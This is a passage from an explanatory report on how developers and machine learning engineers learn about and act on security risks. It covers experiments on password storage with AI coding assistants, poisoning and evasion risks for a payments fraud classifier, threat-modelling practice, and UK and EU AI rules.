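| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Both groups given the security instruction scored significantly higher on the first attempt than both groups without it, even after correction for multiple comparisons. But only 19 of the 40 developers given the instruction met the industry standard on that attempt, although they could have found the right answer with a web search.

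The later request also worked. Of the 41 developers who received it, 35 submitted a new solution, and 19 reached 6 points. The six who changed nothing all thought the passwords were already protected. Most had used Base64, which several called encryption, but it just rewrites data in different characters and anyone can reverse it.

Of the 40 developers given the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. Most of them were probably wrong, because the researchers had assigned developers to groups at random, and only 6 of the 40 who didn't get the instruction protected the passwords at all on their first attempt.

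### Did the AI tools help?

Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI assistants improve security when developers also get security instructions. Their strongest evidence comes from the group given both a security instruction and an instruction to use an AI tool. None of the 13 people who used one submitted unprotected passwords at first, but six of the seven who didn't use one did. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use an AI tool, so they may have paid little attention to the security instruction too. In the group with only the security instruction, where AI was optional, the 11 people who used it averaged 4.2 points and the other nine averaged 3.7.

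Developers with a security instruction averaged 1.8 points in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, an earlier study of freelancers by Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, and 4.0 in the newer study. The researchers also credit AI with this improvement, but the nine developers who didn't use AI scored about twice as high as the earlier group too, so AI can't explain most of the difference. The two studies recruited from different platforms, which may be part of the reason.

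By contrast, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 47 participants, found that those given an assistant based on an older AI model wrote significantly less secure code than the others. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The effect of AI tools seems to depend on the tool and the task, while explicit security instructions helped both before and after these tools became common.

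### Secure code without understanding

Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 computer science students do the password task in a laboratory in 2023. The recordings show why good advice often didn't end up in the code. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt and several other measures to one student, who had not been asked to store passwords securely. The student adopted everything except bcrypt. Another student, who had been asked to store passwords securely, was also advised to use bcrypt but had trouble importing the library. The student asked for a method that needed no library, copied the resulting code without a salt, and scored 2 points.

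A third student copied a solution that scored 6. The code salted passwords correctly, but in the interview afterwards the student was unfamiliar with salting. The copied code is good for the website's users, but it doesn't mean the student could spot missing salting in another system. Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust security advice from AI, yet only two checked each piece of generated code before using it.

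More experienced developers can also know about a risk and not act on it. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None of the engineers they observed mentioned security requirements in their first prompts, even those who had just described the relevant weaknesses in the interview. Engineers who started their careers before AI tools became common did not reliably do better or worse than those who started after. Some had developed their own useful habits, such as asking the assistant at the end whether any security concerns remained.

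Developers who are concerned about a risk can even be less cautious. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about coding agents, which can write code, run commands and change files. About two thirds were very or extremely concerned about leaks of secrets. But developers who had heard of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving an agent's actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use. Developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review, and the adjustment may not have completely removed this effect, so hearing about incidents probably didn't make people careless.

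### Instructions for the AI instead

A company can also give the reminder to the coding assistant. OpenSSF (2025), a group that works on the security of open-source software, recommends giving the assistant standing instructions to consider the security of its code and of the packages it uses. Developers then don't have to remember to ask each time.

Giving a coding assistant security requirements may add little when it already follows good practice. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared a coding agent's work with and without such requirements. In a re-run with corrected test data, the agent produced correct and secure code in one web framework for 20 tasks with the requirements and 17 without them. In another framework, it did so for 19 tasks either way. Neither result was statistically significant. For password hashing, *Open-Source Intelligence for Code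 Provenance* (2026) found that language models scored near the top of its security scale, while older human answers from a programming forum scored at the bottom.

The freelancers' results from 2024 may therefore overstate how much developers now need reminding about passwords. Progress in coding agents may help less with a fraud classifier. An agent can flag MD5 as unsafe without any information about the company, but the training code alone doesn't show that anyone can open two accounts and leave suspicious payments undisputed.

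### Experiments on judging threats

Judging whether a threat is real is closer to the skill that machine learning engineers need. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025) summarises controlled experiments on this task in conventional security, mostly with students. In one, participants judged threats equally well with and without a data-flow diagram, although they thought such diagrams were useful. Another gave four groups different amounts of extra material, including diagrams and output from a language model. Participants given some extra material did no better than those given none, and giving them more didn't help either.

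These results are a reason to be cautious about guidelines. Developers can follow a guideline on password storage by copying a solution. To judge a threat, they have to connect general information to a particular system, and giving them more information didn't make them better at it. Mbaka's participants judged threats that someone else had listed, so the experiments don't show whether extra material would help people think of threats themselves.

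### What carries over to machine learning?

The password instruction specifies what to protect, so the developer only has to find out how. An equally specific instruction at the payments company would be "Don't train on undisputed payments between new accounts until someone has checked them." Whoever writes that has already identified the poisoning risk. If a manager instead writes "Make sure the model is secure," the engineer still has to identify the risk, and may respond with encryption and stronger passwords. The password experiments are therefore good evidence that people will act on a risk someone else has found, but they provide little evidence about how to help people find one.

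A standard remedy is also less certain to help in machine learning. Bcrypt suits almost any website, but adversarial training can make a model easier to attack, as it did with Yamaguchi and Aoki's clothing classifier. A guideline telling every team to use adversarial training would sometimes do harm.

Some measures are nearly as easy to specify as secure password storage, though, and a non-specialist can check whether the developer has carried them out:

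| Instruction | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show merchants only whether a trial payment passes, not its score | Send a trial payment | An attacker can still search by trial and error, but learns less from each attempt |
| Limit the number of trial payments per merchant | Exceed the limit | An attacker can register several merchants |
| Let the shop's chatbot look up orders only for the logged-in customer | Ask for someone else's order | A planted review can still produce a false answer |

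For these measures, the lessons from password security probably apply to machine learning too. Developers often leave out security when it isn't part of the task, so a company should include it in the requirements and check the result before release. It should also supply components that need little setup, since the student who couldn't import bcrypt replaced it with something less secure. Alerts about software packages with known flaws should also help machine learning teams, because those packages pose the same risk in any software.

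Automatic warnings about attacks on the model itself are harder to build. A program can search code for MD5, but code that loads customers' disputes as labels looks the same whether or not the customers are honest. Remedies are also harder to check. Yardim and colleagues could find an unprotected password by looking in the database, while an engineer has to attack a classifier to learn how well it resists evasion. A company can still explicitly ask for that result, for instance by requiring its engineers to report how many frauds the model catches after a program has tried 1,000 changes to each one.

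The effect may differ in size outside a study, even for simple measures. The freelancers knew they were being studied, and Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith consider it unclear how this affects developers' behaviour (*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, 2022). At work, developers also have to weigh a security instruction against deadlines and other requirements. No study seems to have compared the systems machine learning engineers build when given a general security instruction, a specific one or none.

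## Which workplace conditions decide whether engineers learn about the attacks and act?

Machine learning engineers tend to learn what their projects, employers and degrees require. In the 21 interviews by Mink and colleagues, those requirements rarely included adversarial machine learning. Engineers who did know about an attack often worked at companies where no one was responsible for preventing it.

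### How engineers learn

Far more new material on machine learning comes out than anyone can read, and one research scientist in these interviews said it was "a coincidence what you come across". Participants therefore learned mainly what their projects required. Those requirements often came from clients or managers, who participants thought were unlikely to know or worry about attacks on models.

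Several participants had learned about security only from compliance courses. Most of these were general company courses on passwords, phishing and access to data. A few people had taken specialised courses, such as the one for the CompTIA Security+ certificate, often because clients or government agencies required it. One engineer had earned certificates "to convince the big clients". Clients can evidently get engineers to study, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that clients could have asked for. No participant had come across the attacks in a compliance or online course. Some online courses now cover them, including Macquarie University's on Coursera.

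Participants had learned what they knew about the attacks mostly from research papers, podcasts and blogs. The papers were difficult. The defence contractor estimated that one in ten practitioners could read them, and another data scientist had to read a paper three or four times because it skipped the basics. Podcasts and blogs were easier to follow but contained little about defences, and people usually found them by accident. Engineers often started learning about other subjects from a blog post and then studied further, but nobody had done that with these attacks.

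Colleagues also influenced what people learned by recommending courses and explaining difficult papers. Many companies ran hackathons or lunchtime talks, but no participant recalled one about adversarial machine learning or one that involved the security team. After the interviewers explained the attacks, several participants wanted to learn more, while others still considered security a separate field. A lunchtime talk might therefore be enough to get some engineers started.

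### When an attack spans several teams

A poisoning attack enters through the data, but its effect appears only once the model is in use. At many companies, different people handle these stages and don't talk to each other much. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues they weren't sure how their coworkers collected or protected the data, and a data engineer knew little about the models built from it. One data scientist said of a client's data, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train". Several participants assumed such data was safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

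This makes the risk harder to identify, because each team may know only some of the conditions an attack requires. At the hypothetical payments company, where customers' disputes become training labels, the knowledge might be divided like this:

| Condition for poisoning through disputes | Who would know whether it holds |
|---|---|
| Customers' reports decide how payments are labelled | Data engineers |
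| A customer can dispute a payment without evidence | Customer service |
| One person can open two accounts | The team that approves new accounts |
| False labels reach the training data without anyone catching them | Data engineers |
| The company doesn't test new models on payments whose labels customers can't influence | Data scientists |

A data scientist who fills in a threat questionnaire alone would have to guess most of the answers. Customer service staff know whether a dispute needs evidence, but may not know that a model is trained on disputes. If the attack succeeds, the staff who handle fraud losses at the targeted gift-card shop may notice first. The data scientist might then hear only that the model is missing more fraud, mistake this for ordinary drift and retrain on the poisoned labels.

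Engineers may also have little contact with the security team. One participant, a data scientist in banking, expected that team to be the first line of defence against attacks on the models but had never worked on a project with it, saying "We live in two different sets of worlds."

### Responsibility, deadlines and accuracy

Only one of the 21 participants reported a dedicated team for attacks on machine learning. Several others thought the problem was someone else's job, naming the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the company's owner. Some people acted on their own initiative, including a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset "not because anyone asked me to", but because it seemed right. A company can't count on employees to do this, especially when the risk is less obvious than a list of names.

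Engineers who want to add a defence also need time and money. One participant said projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", with no time or energy left for defences. The defence contractor thought proper protection would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year.

Some defences also make the model less accurate. One engineer thought customers would accept this if an attack could ruin the project. An analyst said banks wouldn't, because lower accuracy costs them money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead.

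Whether a defence is worth the lost accuracy depends on the risk of attack. Suppose a defence makes the payments company's classifier miss an extra $400,000 of fraud a year, while a successful evasion campaign would cost $3 million. If the defence stops such a campaign completely, it pays for itself when the chance of one is above 13% a year (0.4/3). The loss of accuracy will show up in the next test, but nobody has a good estimate of the chance of an attack. An engineer who can at least show that anyone can register as a merchant and query the model will have a stronger case than one who only says that evasion exists.

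### Proposals for companies

Mink and colleagues suggest that companies appoint security champions, enthusiastic members of machine learning teams who raise security issues and keep in touch with the security staff. They cite studies of software engineering in which champions improved developers' awareness, communication and use of protective measures. Those studies concerned conventional security, where many developers already knew about common weaknesses. A champion in a machine learning team might know no more about poisoning than their teammates, so they also recommend a specialist role or, at smaller companies, a security employee who understands machine learning. They warn that other developers may then leave security to the expert, and recommend assigning security tasks explicitly.

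Their other main proposal is to build defences into the libraries and cloud platforms that engineers already use. Many participants said they would look there first, and none knew of an existing tool for defending models. But availability alone may not be enough, since few of the practitioners surveyed by Boenisch and colleagues had used any of the existing privacy and security libraries. A defence switched on by default would reach more people, but it would have to suit nearly every model, which adversarial training, for example, does not.

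For now, Mink and colleagues recommend lightweight monitoring, which doesn't reduce accuracy and could show managers whether anyone is attacking. They also recommend that introductory courses cover the attacks and that companies set aside time for security checks during development.

### Why developers who know about security neglect it

For *Software security in practice* (2025), Assal, Morkonda and colleagues interviewed 13 professional software developers about 15 North American companies. The interviews were about conventional software, and at least some took place in 2018 or earlier, since the researchers presented early results that year. They are still useful here because they separate knowledge from motivation.

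Some of these developers neglected security because they lacked the time, tools or expertise. Others saw no benefit in it or thought another team was handling it. One developer said "nobody would blame me as much" for a bad security decision as for one that stopped the software from working, and also thought small companies were rarely attacked. Stubbornness was another reason, as with a programmer who kept misusing a framework despite repeated arguments with a manager.

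Other developers took security seriously because they feared failing an audit, wanted a promotion or cared about their users. Seeing colleagues spend time on security also helped, as did seeing a practical example of how their own code could cause harm. Assal and colleagues argue that companies should encourage personal conviction, since research on motivation links it to better learning and performance. They did not measure the security of anyone's code, so the interviews don't show how much difference conviction makes.

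Participants preferred to learn about security while doing their ordinary work. At one company, reviewers who found a security problem came to the developer's desk and drew an explanation on the board. Another company had a "security council" of in-house experts who commented on designs. Machine learning teams could copy both ideas, but only if the reviewers and experts know about adversarial machine learning attacks.

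### How large organisations practise threat modelling

Regular threat modelling could bring the separated teams together. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. They looked for people directly involved in threat modelling, so these organisations were probably ahead of most. They interviewed no developers, and the study was not about machine learning.

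A typical session included the developers, an architect, the product owner (who decides the team's priorities) and someone from the security team to guide the discussion. Participants said sessions uncovered threats and made developers more aware of security. In one case, threat modelling before a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack. Incident responders rarely attended, although two participants thought they would be useful because they know what attackers really do. For the fraud classifier, the equivalent would be someone who reads customers' disputes.

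Few participants expected developers to manage alone. One thought that teams could do nearly all of the work after seeing it done once, except for a "last 5%" that only security experts notice. For a machine learning system, that missing part could easily include attacks on the model, because a facilitator from conventional security may not know them either. Worked examples were of limited help because teams tended to repeat the threats in the example and overlook others.

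Security teams did not have enough staff to help everyone, and many were still working through a backlog of systems already in use. Threat modelling was therefore mostly a one-off, even though participants agreed that it should be repeated. Follow-up was also weak because product owners had other priorities and teams sometimes assumed that another team would fix a problem.

Most participants cared more about getting developers to think about security than about the quality of the threat lists they produced. One said of threat modelling, "You can't really do something wrong". That may encourage beginners, but the lists can be wrong. Tuma and colleagues, for example, rejected more than half of the threats that one automotive team had listed. An organisation that never checks its lists won't know whether its developers are getting better at finding threats.

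### What standards and laws require

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires cyber security training to include AI security content and to be "tailored to the specific roles and responsibilities of staff members". It also requires organisations to train developers in "secure coding and system design techniques specific to AI development". Developers are required to analyse threats, but the code only recommends that they cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference.

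ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains almost identical provisions on training and threat modelling. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard doesn't bind companies by itself, but clients can write it into contracts. Such contracts could matter because engineers in the interviews took security courses when clients demanded them.

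The EU's AI Act is binding, but its general training duty is about "AI literacy", not security. According to SAIG's website, the duty in Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, regardless of a system's risk level. The original text, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

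An amending regulation softened this duty. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the new wording quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

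The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A course on biased or false answers might well meet the requirement without mentioning poisoning.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do call for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples (Article 15). But the amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 15 also concerns how well a system resists attacks, not what its developers can identify.

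### Skill or attendance?

A company can show much more easily that it held a course than that its engineers learned to find risks. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, written before the amendment, advises businesses to keep records of training sessions and notes that the law requires no formal certificate. The training provisions in the UK code and the ETSI standard don't require a test of what developers have learned either.

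Mandatory training can also leave out software security. Most of the developers interviewed by Assal and colleagues had attended mandatory security training when they started their jobs, but it usually covered passwords, phishing and company rules. Only three described introductory training that included software security. In a global survey of coders' workplaces, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) found gaps in practice, culture and training (*Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*).

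The case for mandatory training is that it reaches engineers who would otherwise hear about the attacks only by chance. It can also require more than attendance; one of the developers had to pass exams on the training topics. A product manager in the same study said that regular compulsory training had been "quite effective", and that the company had made it less frequent as people improved. This is one person's impression, but a company at least has to look at the results of its training to adjust it in this way.

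Several of the Dutch security staff feared that developers would treat compulsory threat modelling as a box to tick, and one expected them to "just not write stuff down anymore". Verreydt and colleagues found that organisations rarely required it except for critical applications. The password experiments suggest that a direct request can work when someone checks the result, although a stored password is easier to check than a list of threats.

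An employer could make such a requirement harder to meet as a mere formality by asking engineers about their own systems. At the payments company, an assessor could ask a data scientist who outside the company can change a training label, and then compare the answer with how the dispute form works.
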